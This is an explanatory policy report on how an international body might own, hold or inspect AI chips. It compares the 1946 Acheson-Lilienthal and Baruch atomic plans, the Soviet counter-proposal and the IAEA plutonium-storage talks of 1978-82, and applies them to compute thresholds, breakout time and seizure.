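# Ownership, Custody and Safeguards: Three Models of International Control over AI Chips

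## What does it mean to own, hold or inspect AI chips?

International control of AI chips is a proposed form of arms control. States would place the processors that train the most capable AI systems under a common authority, so that no government or company could secretly use them to build a forbidden system. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several such treaties since 2023. Some would gather the chips into a limited number of known buildings, which is called consolidation.

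Consolidating AI chips does not determine who owns them. Under the ownership model, an international body could own the chips and run the buildings that house them, as a 1946 American plan proposed for the dangerous parts of atomic energy. Under the custody model, an agency could hold chips that still belong to a state or a company. Under the safeguards model, the owners could keep and run their chips while inspectors check what the chips do, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects national nuclear plants. The three models might look alike from the outside in normal times, but their differences become clear when a government leaves the treaty or tries to take the chips.

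### What the chips are, and why drafters aim at them

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that does a huge number of simple calculations at once. Examples include Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it using large amounts of data, and ordinary processors are far too slow for this. A frontier project, which aims to build one of the most capable models of its day, needs tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's hardware.

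A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. As of mid-2026, the largest run with a public estimate was Grok 4's, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. By this method, one Google TPUv7 chip equals about 2.3 H100s. The conversion uses peak rates, so relative performance on real workloads can differ.

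*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and forbid clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. If a training run gets half of that in practice, 16 H100s need about a week to do 10²² FLOP and two years to do 10²⁴. A hundred thousand H100s need less than three hours for 10²⁴ FLOP, and about two months for a run the size of Grok 4's.

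Drafters target chips because they are physical objects, while the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and finished models) are files, which are hard to control because anyone with one copy can make another. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control chips: large clusters are detectable, because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of power; whoever controls the hardware can exclude others from it; computing power is easy to measure; and very few firms can make the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines made by one Dutch firm, ASML. Huawei's chips, about 6% of the 2025 total, come from a separate Chinese supply chain.

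Price also helps, because large holdings of AI chips are too expensive to be accidental. An H100 cost about $34,000 at release, so 16 of them cost more than half a million dollars, and anyone who accumulates a hundred thousand does so deliberately.

Although AI chips can be counted, not all of them have been traced to their owners. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a named company. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknowns. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones, and a legal limit of 16 chips is far below that size. This problem affects all three models equally, because an agency cannot own, hold or inspect a chip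 it has not found.

### Who owns the chips now

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google, the largest owner, owns around a quarter of all the capacity sold since 2022, about three quarters of it on chips of Google's own design. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to a research listing on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page.

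The companies that train the best-known models often rent their chips. In December 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Both owned very little of this capacity; they rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. The owner and user are sometimes from different countries. For example, Epoch AI's table of data centres lists the Emirati company G42 as the owner of the Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates and OpenAI as its user.

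These figures, from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, assign ownership informally and are not a register of legal title. According to the notes, outside investors own part of some sites through joint ventures, and other sites serve as collateral for loans. The "China" category covers companies based in China, whether or not the state owns them, and leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. A treaty that transferred title would first have to establish who holds it.

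### Four rights over a chip

"Control" is a loose term for several rights that a treaty can assign separately. Title is legal ownership. Possession is physical control of the chips and the building around them. Permission to use is the power to decide which computations may run. The right to remove or disable is the power to take chips away or make them stop working. In their pure forms, the three models distribute these rights as follows.

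| Right | Ownership model | Custody model | Safeguards model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | International body | State or company | State or company |
| Possession | International body, or an operator under its licence | Agency, which holds the chips or controls access to them | State or company |
| Permission to use | International body | Agency, on terms agreed with the owner | State or company, within the treaty's limits |
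| Right to remove or disable | International body | Agency can withhold the chips; the owner can reclaim them on agreed terms | State or company; the agency can only report a breach, unless the treaty gives it more |

Ownership differs from custody in who holds title to the chips, and custody differs from safeguards in who possesses them. Actual texts blur the three models in the lower two rows. For example, Scher and colleagues' approval rule for mid-sized training runs gives coalition authorities a say over how chips are used, regardless of who holds title. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, who need none of the four rights, and four include kill-switches, which build a right to disable into the hardware. None of the controls in their tables transfers title, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they surveyed technical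 mechanisms and left out proposals that only discuss institutions. A reader of a draft that mentions "international control" can still check which of the four rights each clause transfers, and to whom.

### One data centre under three models

The example here is a hypothetical private data centre with 100,000 H100s. The company that runs it has borrowed against the chips and rents them to an AI laboratory, and the host state has joined the treaty. At the release price, the chips alone would cost $3.4 billion. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so the chips would draw about 70 megawatts at full load, and the whole site perhaps twice that. Epoch AI's table includes a real data centre of this size. Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's AI company built in Memphis, had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and has since grown.

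Under the ownership model, the company sells the chips to the international body, or the body takes them and pays compensation. The company may stay on as a contractor. Its lenders need repayment or new collateral. The laboratory becomes the body's customer and has to apply for computing time, and the body pays to replace the chips as they age. The host state has a plant on its territory that neither it nor its citizens own, and it would probably have to grant the plant the kind of legal immunity that the premises of international organisations have.

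Custody is more awkward for the company, which still owns the chips and owes the loans on them but can send its engineers in only when the agency agrees. Someone has to settle who pays for electricity, repairs and any outage the agency causes. The host state has to accept a permanent foreign staff that can lock the state's own citizens out. The agency has to guard and perhaps operate an industrial site, which requires a different kind of organisation from an inspectorate.

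Under safeguards, the company continues to operate. It reports the site to the treaty body, which makes it a declared facility, and states how many chips it has and what they are for. Inspectors visit, count the chips and set up cameras, as described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). The company's main worry is that inspection could leak commercial or military information. The host state passes a law that requires the company to admit inspectors. The agency gains information about the site and the right to raise an alarm, but no physical control over the site or its chips.

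### How chips differ from uranium

Much of the vocabulary here comes from atomic energy, and it fits chips imperfectly because people can use a chip over a network without possessing it, as they would have to with uranium. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can get around controls based on the hardware's location by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. An agency therefore gains little from holding a data centre unless it also controls the network traffic. A finished model can also be sent out over the network, and an agency that later recovers the chips does not recover the model. Scher and Thiergart note that a forbidden training run does not need one large site, since advances in distributed training let many data centres act as one, so even a site of 5,000 chips may need watching.

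Chips, unlike reactor fuel, are also not used up. Natural uranium needs enrichment before it can go into a bomb, but new software can switch a chip from permitted to forbidden work. Counting chips therefore proves only that they are still there, not what they have been used for. Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which the data centre logs what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. This can require nearly complete records. On the assumptions above, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, and the example data centre has 876 million chip-hours in a year. If inspectors accounted for 99.9% of them, the remainder would be enough for three forbidden runs of that size. A run on Grok 4's scale would be very hard to hide in the unexplained hours, since it would take about 16% of the year's capacity.

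Unlike stored uranium, AI chips become outdated within a few years. For leading chips since 2017, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, although older chips stay in wide use for other work. Computation per dollar doubles about every two and a half years, so the computing power that cost $3.4 billion in the example would cost about $1.7 billion to buy new two and a half years later. If an agency stored other people's chips unused, the chips would steadily lose value, and owners would press for them to be run or for compensation. An agency that took charge of today's chips and neglected new production would soon control only a minority of total computing capacity, because the capacity sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months.

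The other large difference is who the owners are. In 1946 the American government owned the only plants that had made material for atomic bombs, while today's chips belong mainly to companies with shareholders, lenders and tenants. Treaties bind states, so a government would need domestic law to transfer any of the four rights from a company to an agency. Transferring title would also lead to a dispute over the price, which would be in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

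### Withdrawal, breakout and seizure

Withdrawal means that a state leaves the treaty by the treaty's own procedure, usually after a period of notice. It is lawful, unlike a breach, in which a state remains a party but breaks the rules. When a state withdraws, the parties must settle who keeps the chips, which they could postpone while it was a member.

Breakout time is how long a state needs to do something forbidden after deciding to break or leave the rules. For chips, it depends heavily on what is forbidden. If a state has the 100,000-chip data centre in working order, with data and code ready, it can pass 10²⁴ FLOP within an afternoon. That alone would not be a catastrophe, since Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in public use, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run like Grok 4's, which would take two months, is closer to what a rival government would fear.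 Custody adds whatever time the state needs to get into the building and make the chips run without the agency's help. Safeguards add almost nothing, since the state or its companies already have the chips and the staff.

The word "seizure" can refer to two opposite events. In a host-state seizure, a state takes control of chips on its own soil that an agency owns, holds or inspects. The agency may keep legal title while someone else uses the chips. The United States is the host state with the most chips within reach, because nearly three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity is on its soil. In an enforcement seizure, the treaty body or other states take chips away from a violator, normally on territory where the violator controls the police and the army. It is hard to imagine moving 100,000 chips out of a hostile country, so the enforcers would more likely disable them.

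## Why did the 1946 American plan call for international ownership?

The ownership model comes from a plan that five American consultants wrote in early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The United Nations had just set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find ways to keep atomic energy for peaceful uses, and the State Department needed a position. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson headed a committee that gave most of the work to a board under David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. Much of the plan's philosophy came from another board member, Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own and run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry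 and license the rest. By their own account, the consultants were sceptical of the idea at first but came to support it because they could find no tolerable alternative.

### Why the board distrusted inspection

The obvious alternative was a treaty under which each nation promised not to build bombs, ran its own atomic industry and let inspectors in. The board objected to this first on technical grounds. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium as it produces heat, and the plutonium can be used in a bomb or as fuel in a power reactor. Peaceful and military programs therefore use the same mines, refineries and reactors, and differ only near the end of the process. An inspector at a reactor would find only legal activity, and would have to work out what the owner meant to do with the plutonium.

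Because material could leave the lawful route at any point, inspectors would have to watch everything. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a history written for Congress by a Congressional Research Service analyst, the board reasoned that this would take a great many inspectors, and that having so many foreigners inside a country's industry would cause friction. The board thought Americans would resent them as much as anyone.

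The main objection to national ownership was political. If nations may run plants that are a short step from making bombs, each has reason to fear that another is taking that step, and so has a motive to prepare in secret. More inspectors would not remove that motive. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that a ban would even encourage evasion, presumably because a state that cheated successfully would be ahead of every state that complied.

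The board also doubted that inspectors could keep up with the field. The Oak Ridge plants that separated uranium-235, the kind used in bombs, from other uranium were enormous in 1946, but later plants could be smaller, and inspectors who did no research of their own might not recognise them. The board also thought good scientists would not want to join what amounted to a police force.

The board changed what counts as an offence. An inspection treaty lets a nation mine uranium as long as it isn't for bombs, but under the board's plan only the Authority may mine it. A national uranium mine is therefore a violation, or "red light", from the day it opens, as is a national plutonium reactor, and nobody has to prove what either is for. The board also expected such violations to be hard to hide, since a secret bomb programme needs a mine, a refinery and a reactor or separation plant, all of them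 large and distinctive. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, the board suggested that the Authority present its evidence to the International Court, which could then ask the state to open the site.

A ban on national mining makes any uranium mining by a nation a warning sign, but a ban on all mining would give just as clear a warning. The board proposed international ownership because it also wanted uranium mined and reactors run, for power and research, and somebody had to be allowed to do that work. An international body was the only operator the board could think of that would not bring back national rivalry.

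### What the Authority would own and what it would license

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* put uranium and thorium first, because every known way of releasing atomic energy started with uranium. The Authority would own or lease useful deposits worldwide, survey continuously for more, and do all the mining. It would also own the refineries and stockpiles, and sell by-products such as vanadium and radium through ordinary commercial channels. Its geologists would need the right to enter every country. The board hoped they would use this right less as surveys ruled regions out, though they would keep the right to return. The report left open how to compensate the former owners, and which mines to work when the world did not need all their output.

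The board thought the production plants were the most dangerous part of the industry. These were reactors like those at Hanford, which made plutonium, and separation plants like those at Oak Ridge. The Authority would build, own and operate all of them. The plants would also produce a great deal of heat. The board suggested that the Authority could turn this into electricity and hand it over at the plant to the host state, which would decide how to distribute it.

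Although the Authority's job was to prevent atomic war, it would be the only body to do research on atomic explosives. The board reasoned that someone had to know where the line between dangerous and harmless work lay, and that if another material turned out to be explosive, the Authority should find out first.

Nations and private bodies would do the rest, partly under licence. A nation that wanted a research reactor would send its design to the Authority, which would approve or correct it, issue a licence and lease the fuel. The fuel would remain the Authority's property, and the lease would give the Authority's staff a right to visit. The visitors would be working scientists, who could give advice and look around on the same trip. The terms for power reactors were stricter. These reactors could have no opening for inserting uranium or thorium and no removable structural parts, and the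 Authority's staff would visit them frequently. The board did not expect any power reactor licences for several years, because the Authority's plants would not yet have made enough fuel.

| Activity | Who holds title | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium mines, refineries and stockpiles | Authority (it may lease deposits) | Authority |
| Plants that make plutonium or separate uranium-235 | Authority | Authority |
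| Research on atomic explosives | Authority | Authority |
| Research, isotope and power reactors of safe design | State or private body for the reactor, Authority for the fuel | State or private body, under licence |
| Other research, purification of isotopes | State or private body | State or private body, under light controls |

The plan therefore combined international and national activities. The board wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that the Authority should take over only the activities that security required and leave as many as possible to nations. Under the arrangement for leased fuel, a state would hold fuel that belonged to the Authority, which is the reverse of the custody model.

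How much of the industry could stay in national hands depended heavily on a technique called denaturing. The Authority would mix the leased fuel with another isotope, a chemically identical form of the same element, so that the fuel would still work in a reactor but would make a poor bomb or none. A state would need a separation plant to undo this. Within weeks of publication, the public had taken denaturing for a complete safeguard, and twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer, wrote a correction that the State Department (1946) released in April. They estimated that a state would need one to three years to build the plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but only some months if it already had the plants. They concluded that denaturing would help but could not remove the danger by itself. Wu noted that by 1972 nobody had demonstrated denaturing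 in practice. Without denaturing, most of the power reactors in the fourth row of the table would have had to move to the second, and the Authority would have owned nearly the whole industry.

### Why the plants had to be spread out

The board knew that legal title would not stop an army from seizing a plant, and it did not think the Authority could defend a plant against the state in which it stood. A United Nations guard might be desirable, but would be "little more than a token". *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* instead proposed to remove the advantage of seizure by distributing plants and stockpiles among nations, under a plan written into the charter. A state that seized those on its own soil would then find that its rivals had similar ones on theirs. A nation could choose the site within its borders, but could not choose to have a larger share of plants than its neighbour.

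The Authority would also keep stockpiles as small as good engineering allowed, and denature or dilute them where it could, to delay weapons production after a seizure. Under these conditions, the board estimated that a state would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to influence a war, and other states could use that time to arm. The plan thus aimed to make seizure obvious, slow to produce weapons, and no more effective than what every other state could do, though seizure would remain possible.

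The plan was weakest during the transition. In 1946 all the large plants were American, and a balance between countries would take years to build. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured its American readers that the plants would remain in the United States throughout this period, and that if the plan broke down the country would be in a "favorable position" and could take over the available facilities to prepare for atomic war. That would be a host-state seizure, and for some years only the United States could have carried one out. The passage would probably have given the Soviet government reason to distrust the plan.

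### How Baruch changed the wording

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to present the American case at the United Nations. Oppenheimer briefed Baruch's team in April 1946. According to Hancock's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Oppenheimer said that the task was easier because the only vested interests in the industry were American, but that the plan was entirely incompatible with the Soviet system. He advised making an honourable proposal anyway and finding out whether the Soviets were willing to cooperate.

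Baruch's team worried instead about property. Wu traces the change to Fred Searls, a mining engineer on the delegation who doubted that anyone could manage all the world's deposits, and to mining executives who came to Baruch to argue against international ownership. One executive predicted trouble over wages and between managers of different nationalities. John Hancock, who had written the April memorandum, objected that international ownership violated the rights of private enterprise. He added that a country would never give up mines that its economy depended on and that produced uranium as a by-product. He preferred more inspection. Acheson answered that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard, and the two men did not resolve their disagreement. For raw materials, Baruch's team chose the word "dominion", which was vague enough to cover licensed private mines.

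*The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech Baruch gave on 14 June, called for "managerial control or ownership" of all atomic activities that might threaten world security. The Authority would have dominion over uranium and thorium, in a form that varied with the geology and economics of each deposit. It would have complete managerial control over plants making dangerous quantities of bomb material, and would have to own what they produced. The board's plan had the Authority own the dangerous plants, but the "or" in Baruch's meant that someone else might hold title to a plant as long as the Authority ran it and owned its product. In this report's terms, possession and permission to use were still compulsory, while title to mines and plants had become negotiable.

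Baruch kept the proposal to scatter the plants but was less optimistic about how long a state that seized one would need to build a bomb. He thought it might take 12 months, and perhaps much less if the state had prepared in secret. He also demanded that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto the punishment of a violator, a clause the Soviet Union especially disliked.

### The majority plan: ownership in trust

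Ten of the twelve members of the UN commission backed the American principles in a vote on 30 December 1946, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The commission's first report further weakened the proposal for international ownership of raw materials. It did not require the agency to own mines or unmined ore, and control would begin only when someone dug the ore out. According to Bertrand Goldschmidt, who advised the French delegation, the members spent many sessions debating who should own ore in the ground before leaving it to the states. Goldschmidt also writes in *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986) that, in return, the agency would own all uranium and plutonium from the mined ore onwards, own and manage every plant that a state could readily turn to making explosives, license all other plants, and set mining quotas for each country.

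The commission's second report, of September 1947, described the agency's ownership as "in the sense of a trust exercised on behalf of signatory States jointly" (quoted in Wu). A trustee holds legal title but has to use the property for someone else's benefit and on terms someone else has set. The treaty would closely limit the agency's right to dispose of what it owned. The agency would need each state's agreement on where plants stood in that country and on compensation for its ores. The treaty itself would lay down the principles for balancing plants and stockpiles among nations, because that balance was too important for the agency to decide.

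Trusteeship was a serious answer to the objection that an ordinary owner of the world's plutonium could change the balance of power by moving it from one country to another. A trustee under a detailed treaty could not lawfully do this. But tighter rules also make an agency slower, and any change to the treaty would have required new negotiations between the same rivals.

### The Soviet counter-proposal of June 1947

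The Soviet Union's first proposal, in June 1946, was a convention that banned atomic weapons and required states to destroy existing ones within three months. Each state would enforce the ban on itself through its own laws. Goldschmidt says this amounted to unilateral American disarmament. In October, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November, the foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which describes cables from Stalin's archive.

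On 11 June 1947 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a full alternative. Countries would keep their mines and plants, and an International Control Commission, within the framework of the Security Council, would inspect them periodically. Its inspectors could enter any mine, plant or store, weigh and analyse materials, check the accounts against the stocks, and carry out a special investigation if they suspected a violation. The commission could recommend measures to governments and to the Security Council, but had no power to take anything away. The Soviet side refused continuous inspection, arguing that it would become supervision and management, a distinction that fairly marks the limit of the safeguards model.

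The Soviet Union objected to international ownership on grounds of sovereignty. Gromyko called the idea "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said it would let the agency interfere in the internal life of states. The Soviets also had a military objection, because they relied on secrecy about the location of their industry and armed forces to protect them from American atomic attack. A worldwide uranium survey would have brought in foreign geologists long before the Americans gave up their bombs. Soviet delegates insisted that the ban on weapons come into force before the inspection treaty, while the Americans wanted the opposite order.

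The board's central assumption, that an international body would be nobody's rival, was also flawed. Nine or ten of the commission's twelve members usually sided with the United States. A government that expected to lose most votes inside the Authority would have seen the Authority as a rival with a legal right to run plants on that government's territory.

On 5 April 1948 the UN Atomic Energy Commission rejected the Soviet plan by nine votes to two. In a joint statement, experts from Canada, China, France and Britain gave the reasons: the plan would not prevent anyone from diverting material, gave inspectors no effective means of finding secret plants, and had no provision for prompt enforcement. They added that it was unrealistic to expect any nation to renounce atomic weapons without assurance that all the others would be prevented from making them. Six weeks later the commission declared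 an impasse in its *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1948), with no draft treaty.

Goldschmidt had helped write the joint statement, but by 1986 he was no longer sure of it. By then 127 countries without atomic weapons had promised never to make them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their plants remained under national control and were visited by international inspectors, an arrangement the experts had called unrealistic. The Soviet plan had even covered uranium mines, which the later inspections left out. Goldschmidt still believed international management was better than periodic inspection, but he thought his side had rejected a good plan by insisting on a better one.

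His second thoughts should be taken seriously, but the record of 1946–48 is poor evidence about which model works. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up on Christmas Eve 1946, six days before the vote on the American principles. Gromyko said much later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Goldschmidt himself doubted that any agreement could have made either power renounce the weapon in 1948. Probably no plan would have worked between those two governments, and inspection later succeeded mostly in countries that had already decided not to build bombs.

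### How much carries over to chips

The board's best argument for international ownership also applies to AI chips, but there it doesn't require international ownership. Under the 16-chip limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, any larger hidden cluster is a violation, so an inspector who finds one doesn't need to ask what it is for. This provides the same warning as the "red light" of 1946, and it would work just as well if a private company owned every declared chip in the world.

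A chip cluster is harder to find than a mine. The board relied on a secret bomb programme being large enough to detect, but the size of a secret chip cluster depends on what the treaty forbids. If chips run at half their rated speed, a state that wanted to repeat a training run as large as Grok 4's within a year would need about 16,000 H100s. These would draw about 11 megawatts, roughly enough for satellites to find them. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same draft's limit on training, the state would need only 32 chips, which fit in four standard servers. The chip factory is probably the closest equivalent to the uranium mine, but a chip authority would start with millions of chips already sold, whereas the Authority would have started when most of the world's uranium was still in the ground.

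The board's problem of judging intent also arises inside a declared data centre, because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. A limit counted in FLOP helps because it restricts the amount of computation rather than its purpose, and an inspector can in principle measure that amount. But nobody can measure it from outside the building, the way they can see that a mine is open. Someone has to check the logs or watch the machines, which is the kind of close inspection that the board hoped to avoid and the Soviet delegates refused.

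The argument from expertise is stronger for AI than it was for atomic energy, because AI changes faster. But it does not require ownership either. The Soviet plan gave its inspectorate its own research laboratories to keep its staff up to date, and a body that inspects chips could have them too. It is less clear whether such a body should also study the systems it forbids, as the Authority would have studied explosives.

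Spreading the plants across countries, as the 1946 plan proposed, would work poorly for AI chips. The plan relied on a year's delay between seizing plants and having a useful number of weapons, but 100,000 working H100s could repeat Grok 4's training run in two months. So much of the world's computing capacity is in the United States that a balance between countries would require either closing a good part of the American capacity, which would be very expensive for the chips' owners, or building very large data centres in China and elsewhere, which would give more governments something worth seizing.

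The remaining reason, rivalry, does support the 1946 conclusion. Inspectors can report what a government or its companies do with 100,000 chips, but the operators keep the chips, and other governments will still worry about what happens after the inspectors leave. If drafters think this fear would wreck the treaty, they have to remove the national operators. A ban on all large-scale computing would do that without a new operator, since the chips could stay switched off. But if the chips are to keep working, for medicine or ordinary business, another body must run them. Baruch's wording suggests that this body need not hold title to the chips, but it would have to hire the engineers and decide whose programs run first.

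## How can an agency hold material that states still own?

An international agency that held atomic material or AI chips for their owners would need a contract like a warehouse's, which fixes who can collect the goods and when. Between 1953 and 1982, diplomats and experts tried several times to devise such a contract for fissile material, the plutonium and uranium that can fuel reactors or bombs. They worked out where to store the material and how to count it, but could not agree on whether the agency could refuse to give it back.

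### Eisenhower's bank

By late 1953 the Soviet Union had its own atomic weapons, and neither it nor the United States was likely to hand its plants to an international owner. On 8 December, in his *Atoms for Peace* speech to the United Nations General Assembly, President Eisenhower (1953) made a smaller proposal. He asked governments with atomic stockpiles to contribute some of their uranium and fissile material to a new agency. The agency would be responsible for the material's "impounding, storage and protection", in a bank that scientists would make "essentially immune to surprise seizure". It would then allocate the material for use in farming, medicine and, above all, electricity generation. Eisenhower expected the first contributions to be small, and thought governments could make them without first agreeing on worldwide inspection.

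The speech left open whether a government that contributed material would keep any claim to it. Fischer, who had worked at the IAEA since its founding, recalled in the memoir *Looking back* (1987) that the bank was chiefly meant to reverse the arms race by drawing down American and Soviet stocks until neither side had enough for a surprise knockout blow. The bank would not have done this if governments could take their material back on demand.

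Fischer also explains why the bank failed. By 1957, when the IAEA opened, it was clear that the two powers would not disarm this way. Competitive nuclear power was much further off than Eisenhower had thought, and there was a glut of nuclear material, so the bank would have had few customers even if someone had supplied it with material.

### What the IAEA Statute kept

The bank still exists on paper in the IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute. Under Article IX, a member may make as much fissile material available as it chooses, on terms it agrees with the IAEA. The member can keep the material at home or, if the IAEA agrees, put it in an IAEA depot. The IAEA must protect the material it possesses against weather, theft, sabotage and "forcible seizure". It must also spread out its fissile material so that no country or region holds a large concentration. This requirement kept the 1946 idea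 of a balance between countries.

Article IX has no rule about title, and its terms fall somewhere between a gift and a deposit. The contributing member is normally reimbursed. It cannot choose which project uses its material or require the IAEA to keep that material separate, and it needs approval from the IAEA's Board of Governors to change the amount. Its position is therefore closer to having a claim on a quantity of material than to owning particular items.

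Article XII.A.5 is much closer to custody. It covers the IAEA's own projects and other arrangements where the parties have asked for its safeguards. A state that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel may use it for research or in reactors it specifies, whether existing or under construction. To prevent stockpiling, the IAEA can require the state to deposit any excess with the agency. If the state later asks for it back, the IAEA must return it "promptly", for use under the same conditions.

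That last sentence of the clause can be read in two ways. A state could argue that the IAEA must return the plutonium on request and check afterwards that the use is peaceful. The IAEA could argue that it must return plutonium only for a permitted use, and so may first satisfy itself that the use is permitted. On the second reading, the IAEA could withhold a state's own property indefinitely. The ambiguity did no harm for twenty years because nobody used the clause. No member state has ever sought to activate the Statute's deposit provisions, according to *The Other Fissile Material* (2018), a report by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre.

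### The plutonium storage talks of 1978–82

Interest revived in the 1970s, after India set off a nuclear explosion in 1974 and governments came to expect a boom in reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel. In December 1978 the IAEA's director general convened an expert group to work out how to apply Article XII.A.5. The group spent about three years on a single plan. *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage* (de Montmollin, 1983) recounts that in early 1982 a group of developing countries proposed a looser plan, and three other countries responded with a stricter one. The original plan became Alternative A, the looser one B and the stricter one C.

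The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005) reprints the group's summary. In all three plans, the state still owned the plutonium it deposited and could hold back a limited amount of excess. The plans differed mainly in how the owner got its plutonium back.

| | Alternative B (loosest) | Alternative A | Alternative C (strictest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes into store | Whatever the owner state calls excess | Whatever the owner state has not declared a use for | The same, but the IAEA can question the declaration |
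| What the owner supplies to get it back | Amount, form, date and destination | A statement of the intended use and quantity | The same, plus any further information the IAEA requires |
| When the IAEA returns it | Promptly on request | Promptly, if satisfied that the use is peaceful, under safeguards and will not create a stockpile | After assessing the use in advance, including that it is not explosive |
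| Checks afterwards | Ordinary safeguards | The IAEA confirms that the state uses the plutonium as stated | The same, plus a review of leftover material |

Suppose a state wants 200 kilograms of plutonium back for a fuel factory. Under B, it names the factory and the date, and the IAEA sends the plutonium. Under C, the IAEA first examines the request, which does not proceed if the state withholds information. The director general can refer a dispute to an advisory body of participating states.

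Alternative A gave the IAEA less room to refuse a return than the table suggests. The hard question in practice was whether the return would create a stockpile, and the owner could settle that by promising to keep the factory's stock below a limit agreed with the IAEA. The IAEA could still object if the declared use was not peaceful, but no state would declare such a use.

The experts had less trouble with the practical side. The IAEA would designate stores at the reprocessing plants and fuel factories where the plutonium would have been anyway, because building its own would have cost too much. This also avoided transporting the plutonium. An agreement with each state would give the IAEA custody of the deposits and supervision of everything that went in or out, although it would not own the buildings.

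This arrangement fits badly with the geographical spread that Article IX requires, since the plutonium would have stayed in the few countries that had such plants. Governments were also not eager to take in more of it. A British minister told the UK Parliament in March 1982 that Britain expected to store only plutonium from reprocessing in Britain.

### Why the talks failed

Berkhout (1997), in *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, lists three problems the experts ran into: what counted as excess, where to put the stores, and on what conditions to release the plutonium. They disagreed most about whether the IAEA could withhold plutonium if it doubted that the use would be peaceful. The group sent all three alternatives to the Board of Governors without recommending any.

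States that wanted to use plutonium had a reason to resist. Many had taken up reprocessing to secure their fuel supply, and they worried that foreign suppliers might cut them off. If they deposited their plutonium with an agency that could refuse to return it, they would still depend on a supplier they could not control. States with no plans for plutonium gave up nothing under the strict version. The IAEA concluded in 2005 that this and similar schemes of the period failed mainly because governments could not agree on what non-proliferation commitments a state had to make before taking part.

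The other cause was that the problem seemed to go away. Nuclear power grew more slowly than planners had expected, and fewer countries built reprocessing plants. The director general asked the Board to let the study continue, but the Board did not approve. By then, according to *The Other Fissile Material*, the states with civil plutonium saw no need for other countries to be involved. In the abstract *International Plutonium Storage*, Turrentine (1983), an official of the US arms control agency, described the remaining task as finding a mechanism attractive to the countries that held plutonium. Each of the three alternatives offered those countries little that they didn't already have.

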